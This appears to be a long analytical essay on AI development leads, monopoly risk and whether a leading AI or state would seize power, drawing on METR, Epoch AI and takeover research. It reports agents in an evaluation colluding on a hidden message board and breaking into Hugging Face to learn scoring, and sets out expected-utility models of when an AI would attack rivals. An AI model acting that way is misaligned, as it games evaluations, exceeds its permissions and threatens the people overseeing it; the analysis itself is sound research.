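The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic explanation for METR's result. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models such as o1. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the training method behind reasoning models a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier speed-up to AI doing the research, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities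 Accelerated?* (April 2026) also found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

METR judged that AI was the main cause, though it thought other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its explanation deserves more weight than nostalgebraist's because it had much more information. But whatever caused the two speed-ups, nostalgebraist's account is especially useful for understanding leads. OpenAI started moving twice as fast and took over the frontier for a time. Anthropic sped up by about the same factor a year later, caught up and went ahead. If two projects start level and one doubles its pace a year before the other, it ends up six months ahead at the new speed. OpenAI did not keep even that lead, because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster before the speed-ups.

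### Secret algorithms and common limits

If the leader's advantage consists mostly of ideas, a rival could in principle close the gap by learning them, but if it consists of chips, the rival has to buy or build more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) offers some evidence on which kind of advantage the leader has. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

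The reader backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that this would make powerful AI much harder to contain, because developers with fairly small computing clusters could reach the frontier once they had the right algorithms. Another reader replied that Kaplan had written "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower who copied the leader's algorithms could therefore train a similar model today but still lack the compute to discover the next improvements as quickly as the leader.

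Kaplan's account also affects Cotra's calculation. If software has accounted for nearly all progress, it has to improve only slightly more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. The speed-up researchers need would then be closer to four times than nine, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This resembles Kokotajlo's prediction that leading companies would go quiet, although Anthropic still sells its models. If Anthropic is right that this information could help its rivals, they do not yet have all of its ideas, and a lead based on those ideas could last as long as the ideas stay secret.

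Developers might also agree to limit the pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies stop at common limits until they could better understand and monitor their models. The limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Such a pause would probably shrink the leader's lead. If it lasted longer than the follower's lag, the follower could reach the limit before the leader moved on. Kaplan, responding to Pachocki, points out that pretraining loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to solve problems and write code, so a developer could stay within the limit and still pull ahead.

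### Observations that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of how long other developers take to match each new frontier model and how quickly capability doubles. Suppose the doubling time falls from six months to three. If followers still take three months to catch up, faster progress is helping the leader, but if their lag has also halved, to six weeks, the leader has gained nothing. The comparison has to include models that companies use internally, because a developer that stopped releasing its best models would otherwise look less far ahead than it was.

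It would also help to know what share of a leader's improvements comes from its own secret work. At 10%, Kokotajlo's correction suggests that a faster takeoff will mostly shorten its lead. At 30%, he thinks a decisive advantage becomes likely, at least if takeoff lasts several years. Companies could estimate this share by checking how many of their important algorithmic improvements were already public, though they would probably not want to publish the answer.

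The next year or so should show whether the current acceleration is self-reinforcing. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should stay close to its new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's progress should speed up again without a matching increase in compute, and so should that of other developers with similarly capable research agents. Another doubling at only one company would be the most worrying result for anyone hoping that power will stay divided.

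Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Models increasingly score near the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks. Better benchmarks still wouldn't measure attack and defence times, which matter just as much in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. Exercises in which AIs attack and defend realistic computer networks could give some idea of whether attack or defence takes longer, but little idea of how long it takes to permanently disable a state.

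## How close frontier AI development is to a monopoly

No company had a monopoly on frontier AI in late 2026. Several American companies were building models of similar ability, and the best Chinese models were some months behind. Estimates of this lag can differ fourfold for the same model, because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

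### Open-weight models

Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the parameters. The lag between the two shows how soon anyone with enough computers can run a model as good as an earlier frontier model. Even a very long lag would not mean there was a monopoly, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with one another.

The research organisation Epoch AI scores models on the index that Anthropic adapted to make AECI. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the frontier since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up once its score was no longer significantly lower than the closed model's. The gap sometimes closed completely. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the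 best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the rate Epoch AI found for the frontier since September 2024, about 14 points a year. The six-month figure therefore seems more realistic. The increase from three months to four is only weak evidence that the gap widened, because Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates.

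Open models lag further behind closed models on tests that their developers cannot see in advance. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, they were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, measured from when the first closed model reached a given score to when the first open model did. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and it has grown since. Some developers probably train their models to do well on famous public tests. However, people who run private tests often rely on outside companies to host open models, and a badly configured host could make a model look worse than it is.

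CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar discrepancy when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own tests, some of which were private. The gap depended heavily on the task. V4 scored 97% on one mathematics test, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% on a test of rewriting software in another programming language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

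Cyber skills matter more than most other AI skills to whether a singleton forms, because a cyberattack looks like the quickest way for a leader to stop its rivals. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap widened again.

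A lag of several months can also mean a large difference in what models can do. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the new flagship model of the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also asked the models to exploit 41 flaws in software that Google's Chrome browser uses. The best American models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

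Developers behind the frontier can still produce dangerous models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to create working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

### Chinese developers

Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long it has been since the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese developers took 14 months to surpass GPT-4, which was the longest gap. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so this comparison overlaps heavily with the one between open and closed models.

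By July 2026 some commentators thought Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) responded to Kimi K3, which had beaten the leading American models in tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website). But a percentage difference in scores doesn't measure how far behind in time Chinese models are, and it can shrink simply because every model is approaching the maximum score.

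In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated Kimi K3's lag in several ways and got very different answers.

| Method | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, using trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch's index, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
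| Epoch's index, using trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Time for Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | about 11 months |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3. Epoch's index covers a wider range and accounts for how hard each benchmark is. scaling01 had to calculate Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index from early results, so those estimates were provisional.

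The lag in the last row is based on when Chinese developers will have a model as good as Mythos Preview, while the lags in the other rows are based on when American developers had one as good as Kimi K3. The forward-looking lag is longer when the leader is improving faster than its followers. It is also closer to the length of time followers would have to survive if the leader turned hostile, but it is a forecast, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months.

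### American companies

The best American company's lead over the next one is much shorter. This table converts the differences between Epoch AI's May 2026 scores into time at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Model | Score | Approximate months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
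| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

The confidence intervals for the four American companies' scores overlap so much that the companies' ranking could be wrong. For instance, GPT-5.5 Pro's true score might be anywhere from about 156 to 167.

Their order has also changed repeatedly. Between early 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each fell about six or seven months behind the index's overall trend at some point, and at other times each was ahead of it or only about a month behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 stayed at the top longer than any other model.

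Meta had fallen almost 20 months behind the trend by February 2026. In April it released Muse Spark, which brought it to within about four months of the leader. Meta may have been closer than it looked in February, because it had not released a leading model for some time. Even so, its return suggests a rich company can rejoin the frontier after falling far behind.

Anthropic may have started to pull ahead in 2026. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's score was rising by 25 points a year and OpenAI's by 14.3. If the two companies started level and kept to those rates, Anthropic would be 10.7 points ahead after a year. Anthropic would have passed OpenAI's score at that point only five months earlier, but OpenAI would need another nine months to reach Anthropic's.

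That projection depends heavily on Mythos Preview. Without that model, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 points a year, and OpenAI would need only about three months to catch up. OpenAI also sped up in 2024, but the lead that followed was short-lived, so a trend over several months is weak evidence that one company will stay ahead.

### Unreleased models

Public scores leave out models that companies use internally. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161, with a 90% confidence interval of 158 to 166. Anthropic may therefore have been ahead all along, even though it looks almost three months behind OpenAI in the table above. Nobody outside the company knows whether the February version was as good as the later one.

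Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff gained access. It released Fable 5, which has almost the same estimated score, about nine weeks after the announcement. A rival that matched Fable 5 on its release day would have appeared level with Anthropic but been about 15 weeks behind Anthropic's internal models, even if Anthropic had built nothing better in the meantime.

Followers also have unreleased models, so the gap between released models understates the leader's true lead only if the leader holds its models back for longer. For example, if that gap is five months, and the leader waits 15 weeks before a release while the follower waits two weeks, the true lead is about eight months. scaling01 thinks American companies wait longer than Chinese ones, partly because they test for safety more thoroughly, which could add a month to the gap with China.

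Epoch AI gives the same warning about its open-weight comparison, because leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The index also doesn't score models with too few public results. Its May data included an unreleased "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind, but no score for it.

### How a lead could become a monopoly

A leading developer could try to buy so much computing power that nobody else could train a comparable model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was even larger. Yet Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, stayed only months behind the frontier.

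Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, also finds it surprising that the big American companies are not further ahead. Lambert (2026) suggests in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that performance may rise only with the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by about the same amount. If so, a leader that outspends its rivals by a constant factor would keep a steady advantage rather than a growing one. It would gain a much larger advantage by buying enough chips to leave rivals with almost none.

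A leader also attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for its next model. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies may be able to afford it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that the number need not fall to one. If AI brings in more than twice what one company spends on training, two companies could split the revenue and both cover their costs. With total revenue of $300 billion and training costs of $100 billion per company, three could break even. But this assumes that competition doesn't reduce total revenue. Companies with nearly identical models would probably cut their prices, so the market might support fewer of them.

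Regulation could protect the leader even if nobody intended it to. Forethought suggests that developers might need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable AI, to stop them from neglecting safety in a race. If approval were slow and expensive, or if the body trusted only established companies, the rule would keep newcomers out.

The leader might also keep its best model for its own research. It would then lose revenue and might lose customers to the next-best company, which is a strong reason to release the model while competition is close. Withholding a model costs less as the lead grows, because customers have no good alternative while they wait. A company backed by a patient investor or a government could also afford to wait longer.

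### Chip controls

Governments can restrict foreign rivals in ways a company cannot. The United States has long limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent them in data centres abroad. A US rule aimed at this practice took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Congress was considering stricter controls in early December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026).

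It is too early to measure the rule's effect. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely.

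Less frequent releases would lengthen Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If each model is five months behind when it comes out and falls another month behind every month until the next one, a release every six months gives an average lag of eight months. One release a year gives an average lag of 11 months, and the lag reaches 17 months just before each release.

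Chip controls mainly increase the lead of American companies as a group. They would not give any one company a monopoly while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close together, but they would remove some of the competitors that could otherwise take their place if two of them fell behind or merged. The controls also encourage Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts thought it was still unclear whether this leaner approach or the American one would work better.

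### How followers catch up

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly identified Chinese developers as the source of large-scale attempts to distil its models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Using a stronger model to grade a weaker one's answers can have a similar effect and is hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

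Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation helps followers keep up. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, even though Chinese developers had less compute. This might be due to distillation, or to followers being able to see which approaches worked. Lambert thinks distillation is a large part of how open models keep up, but expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Distillation also works only while the leader lets outsiders use its model.

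Ideas also spread when researchers change employers, and Lambert said researchers in Silicon Valley commonly discuss their companies' technical secrets with friends after work. Chinese developers share more openly and build on one another's published models, so one company's discovery can quickly help the rest. Lambert still thought open models would most likely remain six to nine months behind.

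The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the gap between the leading company and its rivals grows and shrinks in cycles. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In its account, one company pulls ahead with an advance at the start of each era, and others then work out what it did and copy it. This fits how the gap disappeared in 2024 and returned with OpenAI's reasoning models. If the gap does move in cycles, an average lag of four months can hide periods when the leader is much further ahead. A leader that wanted to stop its rivals would presumably act in one of those periods.

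Anyone who stole the leading developer's model parameters could catch up in a day, at least if they had enough chips to run the model. The leader would still have its staff, unpublished research and chips, so it might pull ahead again.

Antitrust law is another obstacle to a monopoly, because a government can block a merger or break up a dominant company. Forethought expects strong antitrust pressure by default. A government that saw AI as a race with China might be reluctant to apply it.

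A government could also require the leader to sell cheap access to models that are nearly as good as its best. Forethought's most specific proposal is that the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Competitors would then be at most about 11 months behind if effective compute doubles about every 100 days, and about three days behind if it doubled every day. So the longest lead the rule allows, measured in time, would shrink as progress sped up. The rule would work only if the government knew which models the leader had and could force the leader to hand them over.

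### A single Western project

A government could create a monopoly within its own bloc by merging its companies' AI projects into one. The usual argument for doing so is that a merged project would stay further ahead of China because it could pool the companies' chips. Forethought concludes in a rough research note that the effect on the lead is unclear.

Pooling chips would probably lengthen the American lead at first. If three equal American projects merged, the new one would have three times the compute of each original. With effective compute doubling every 100 days, that is worth about five months of progress. The gain would come only once, and China could match it by merging three equal projects of its own, which would return the lead to its previous length. The lead could even shrink if China merged its projects more quickly and efficiently.

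The merged project might also lose part of its advantage. Forethought expects more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation, since separate companies try different approaches and have a strong reason to outdo one another. China might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

The effect of merging AI projects on model theft is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so China would probably try harder and sooner to steal its models. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Governments could improve security without a merger by protecting several companies or setting strict standards for them.

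A merger could lengthen a project's lead but still leave the project worse off if it also made theft more likely. Suppose a theft would erase the lead completely. Using invented probabilities, a six-month lead with a one-in-three chance of theft would average four months, while a nine-month lead with a 60% chance of theft would average only 3.6 months.

Forethought is not convinced by three arguments that a merger is inevitable. The first is that training will become too expensive, but rising costs may leave room for more than one project. The second is that the leader will gain a decisive advantage anyway, but rules such as compulsory sharing could limit the leader. The third is that governments will take control for security reasons, but they can work with several contractors, as they do in defence.

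Forethought tentatively believes that a merger would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power and make a coup easier. A merger would certainly remove independent Western competitors, whatever its effect on the lead over China. A government could let other companies adapt and sell the merged project's models, but this would not restore the lost competition, because those companies would depend on the project for every new model.

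### Signs that a monopoly is forming

The most direct sign of an approaching monopoly would be a growing gap between the best company and the second-best. The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones is a poor substitute, because it could double while three closed developers stayed level. Researchers should measure the gap between companies on private tests and include internal models, which would require companies to give independent evaluators access. Even reporting when staff first used each model would help, since a longer delay before release could mean that a company was starting to keep its best models for itself.

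One large gap would be weak evidence of a monopoly, because leads have opened and closed before. A company staying ahead through several generations of models, while rivals took longer to match each one, would be more worrying. Judging by Epoch's scores, the top two American companies were two or three months apart in May 2026. A lag of 14 months, the time Chinese developers took to surpass GPT-4, would be a major change.

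Control of chips might be an earlier sign of a monopoly than test scores, because a company needs chips before it can train its next model. The useful figures are each developer's share of existing AI chips and of the chips that manufacturers have promised to deliver over the next few years. If one company held most of both, its rivals might still have good models but be unable to train their successors. Governments could also count how many companies begin a new frontier training run each year. If that number fell from four to one, a monopoly would be forming even if the companies' older models still had similar scores.

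## Whether the leader would try to take power

An AI, company or government that could take over the world might still choose not to. Its choice would depend on what it wanted, how confident it was of winning, and what it expected to happen if it failed. People and AIs may differ on all of these, so the behaviour of past governments is only a rough guide to what an AI would do.

### Why an AI might want power

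The usual reason to expect AIs to seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain subgoals help with almost any final goal. Most agents can achieve more if they survive, acquire resources and improve their own abilities. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. An AI might therefore seek power even if nobody had given it that goal.

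Some of these subgoals may be less universal than they seem. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. If he is right, an AI with its own goals might resist the self-improvement that is supposed to put it in charge. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that some of the proposed subgoals plausibly are convergent and others are not. But his findings against convergence assume that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and developers don't train AIs that way.

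The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes what seems to be the best objection, which is that power could help with most possible goals but not with the goals that future AIs actually have. Human intentions, technical limits and training will all shape those goals. An AI that wants to answer a question and then stop, for example, has little use for power. However, developers increasingly train AIs to finish long, difficult tasks, and more money, computing power and permissions help with those. Somebody could also tell an AI to gain power.

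AIs might not have the kind of goals that would lead them to seek power. Joseph Carlsmith argues that systems which pursue goals are better at complex tasks, so developers have a reason to build them, and that training might produce goals nobody intended. Eric Drexler thinks developers could and should build advanced AI without such goals. So far, developers have moved in the direction Carlsmith describes, since the leading models now work as agents for hours or days at a time, though pursuing a task for a day is still far from having a lasting ambition.

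Some also hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would reflect on its goals and abandon the monstrous ones. Bales and his co-authors reply that some intelligent people in history have threatened huge numbers of others without abandoning such goals.

Something like instrumental convergence happened on a small scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. A narrow goal was therefore enough to make hundreds of AIs cooperate in breaking into another company's computers. The incident is much weaker evidence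 that AIs would try to take over the world, because learning how a test is scored doesn't require lasting control of anything.

Trying to seize power may not help an AI achieve its goals, even if having power would help with almost any goal. An AI that wants more computing power could earn money and rent some. If it tried to seize power and failed, its developers might delete it.

### When an attack is worth the risk

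In the simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI always attacks, and it wins if its attack is ready before the other AI's defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then relax this assumption and let the first AI compare the expected value of attacking with the value of leaving its rival alone. It attacks if

*p* × *u*(victory) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(failure) > *u*(no attack)

where *p* is its own estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed, and *u* is the value (or "utility") that it places on each outcome.

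Suppose an AI thinks it has a 92% chance of winning if it attacks, and it values victory at 100 and peace at 60. If a failed attack would only waste some resources, it might value failure at 50. Attacking is then worth 0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × 50 = 96, which is more than the 60 it gets from peace, so it attacks. Now suppose a failed attack would lead others to shut it down and undo its work, an outcome it values at −500. Attacking is then worth 0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × (−500) = 52, which is less than 60, so it holds back even though its chance of winning hasn't changed.

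| Value of a failed attack | Chance of success needed to justify attacking | Choice at 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (no worse than peace) | Any chance at all | Attack |
| 50 | More than 20% | Attack |
| −100 | More than 80% | Attack |
| −500 | More than about 93% | Hold back |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty. The rival might refuse to trade afterwards, or it might retaliate. These penalties are small if the two AIs gain little from trade and have little ability to hurt each other.

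A leader might also hold back because it values peace nearly as much as victory. In the example where failure is worth 50, attacking is worth 96, so an AI that valued peace at 97 would leave its rival alone. An AI whose goals needed only a small share of the world's resources might value peace this highly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest building AIs with bounded utility, which limits how much they can value any outcome.

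An AI would also be less likely to try to take power if it did not know whether it was ahead. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the leader, and that it would have a 92% chance of winning if so and no chance otherwise. Then *p*, its chance of success, falls to 46%, and a failure worth −100 is enough to deter it. It also has more reason to put effort into defence, because a stronger rival might be about to attack.

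This conclusion contradicts a common view in political science, that ignorance about an opponent's strength makes war more likely. The disagreement comes from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's assumption that AIs will not bargain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein drops that assumption and applies Fearon's standard bargaining model to a conflict between AIs and humans. War destroys resources, so there should usually be a peaceful deal that both sides prefer.

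For example, suppose the two sides are arguing over resources worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each expects to get 40 from fighting, so both would be better off with an even split. They might still fight if each believed it had a 70% chance of winning, because each would then expect 60 from a war and no split gives both sides that much.

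They might also fight if the balance of power is changing. If the AIs will have a 90% chance of winning next year, they will be able to demand at least 80, which leaves humans with at most 20. Humans would do better to fight now, when they can expect 40. A promise from the AIs to keep the even split would solve the problem, but nobody could enforce it.

Goldstein expects both problems to be especially bad between AIs and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may rise suddenly. In the example, the humans start the war, so a struggle for control could begin without an AI deciding to seize power. His analysis covers AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. A vastly stronger AI would lose almost nothing by fighting, so the costs of war would offer humans little protection.

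### Why people might hold back

Bostrom gives several reasons why an actor might not use a decisive strategic advantage, and most of them apply more to people than to machines. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of a chapter of his book, they include bounded utility, decision rules that do not maximise anything, confusion, coordination problems and the downsides of a takeover.

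A president who already runs a rich country might gain little from ruling the rest of the world, and could lose everything by trying. Many people also refuse to kill even when it would serve their aims. A government may not realise how large its advantage is until a rival has caught up. By contrast, an AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible might value having all the world's computers twice as much as having half of them.

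People who plan to seize power together also have to trust one another. Bostrom says they risk "being overthrown by some smaller coalition of insiders", the same problem Davidson raised about a trading bloc that outgrows the world. Copies of a single AI might trust each other more easily because they would probably have the same goals.

Bostrom uses the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 as an example of a time when a takeover would not have been worth it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that Americans seriously discussed building up their arsenal, then threatening a nuclear attack and carrying it out if necessary. The government instead tried the much milder Baruch Plan of 1946, offering to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere, with no country able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected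 the plan.

Bostrom attributes American restraint to the moral, economic, political and human damage a nuclear war would do. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive strike, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

Most of these costs would matter much less to an AI, which has no voters and may not care about its reputation. A participant in Grace's reading group argued that an AI without moral rules or an aversion to risk might take a gamble that the United States would not, because it could win the resources of a large part of the universe. One elected government's restraint over four years is some evidence about how other elected governments would act, but it is weak evidence about a dictator and even weaker evidence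 about an AI, especially if the American advantage was never decisive.

### Fear of a rival and less need for helpers

A leader that doesn't want to rule the world might still attack because it expects someone else to take over later. In the earlier example, an actor that valued peace at 60 and failure at −500 held back despite a 92% chance of winning. Suppose it now thinks there is an even chance that its rival will eventually take over, which it also values at −500. Holding back is then worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−500) = −220. Attacking is still worth 52 at a 92% chance of success, and it is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above about 47%.

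A severe penalty for failure deters much less when doing nothing risks the same disaster. The rival can reason the same way, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to fear. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

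AI could also remove a practical obstacle to seizing power, the need for other people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do the work of many of these people, so that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company would need far less cooperation. They are particularly worried about AIs loyal to one leader, AIs with secret loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most capable systems.

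This would weaken several of Bostrom's restraints at once. A plot with fewer conspirators has fewer people who could betray it, and a ruler who does not depend on workers or soldiers can more safely ignore public opinion. Grace remarked in her reading group that even if the United States could have dominated the world in the 1940s, a small group within it would have found this hard. AI might make it easier for such a group.

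Human soldiers will remain an obstacle to a leader seizing power as long as armies rely on them. AIs could become another if developers trained them to refuse illegal orders and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems.

A coup in one country would not by itself create a singleton. But if it happened in the country with the best AI, the new ruler would be free of many of the restraints Truman faced.

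### Threats of sabotage

Rivals might deter a leader that cannot be relied on to restrain itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states are approaching a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that races for dominance through AI endangers every other state, because it will either gain control over them or lose control of its AI. The others therefore have good reason to sabotage the project by secretly degrading its training runs or physically damaging its data centres. If every state expects this response, each should be deterred from seeking a monopoly.

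The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, because a state can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the project succeeds. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks sabotage would work only if the weaker state acted early, since a leader with a large enough advantage would already have trained the AIs it needed. He also expects attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. The weaker state would therefore have to risk war while it still had little evidence that the project was dangerous.

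A rival might not notice the danger. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but not a better algorithm, and Kaplan's account suggests that algorithms have recently contributed more to progress than computing power has. Sabotage might also only delay a project, which could then continue in secret or in better-protected buildings. The threat of sabotage is most credible against a huge national project that needs new construction, and least credible against a software explosion inside existing data centres.

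Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but they point out that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because a state that expected to lose its independence might well go to war to prevent it. The threat of sabotage could therefore stop a race, but carrying it out could start such a war.

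### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons make a failed takeover far more dangerous for the leader than any trade embargo could. Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, summarises the case that even a first strike that destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would be a terrible gamble, because the surviving 5% could still do vast damage to the United States. For example, 25 warheads would survive from an arsenal of 500.

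An attacker would also need an extremely high success rate against each target. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one surviving submarine could be disastrous. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60% chance of destroying them all. It would also have to destroy missile silos and mobile launchers at nearly the same moment, without ever having rehearsed the attack on the real targets.

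Defenders can cheaply make mobile launchers harder to target by hanging nets over roads, building decoys and driving the real launchers faster. Killing the leaders who would order retaliation may not prevent it either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system, known as Dead Hand, designed to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

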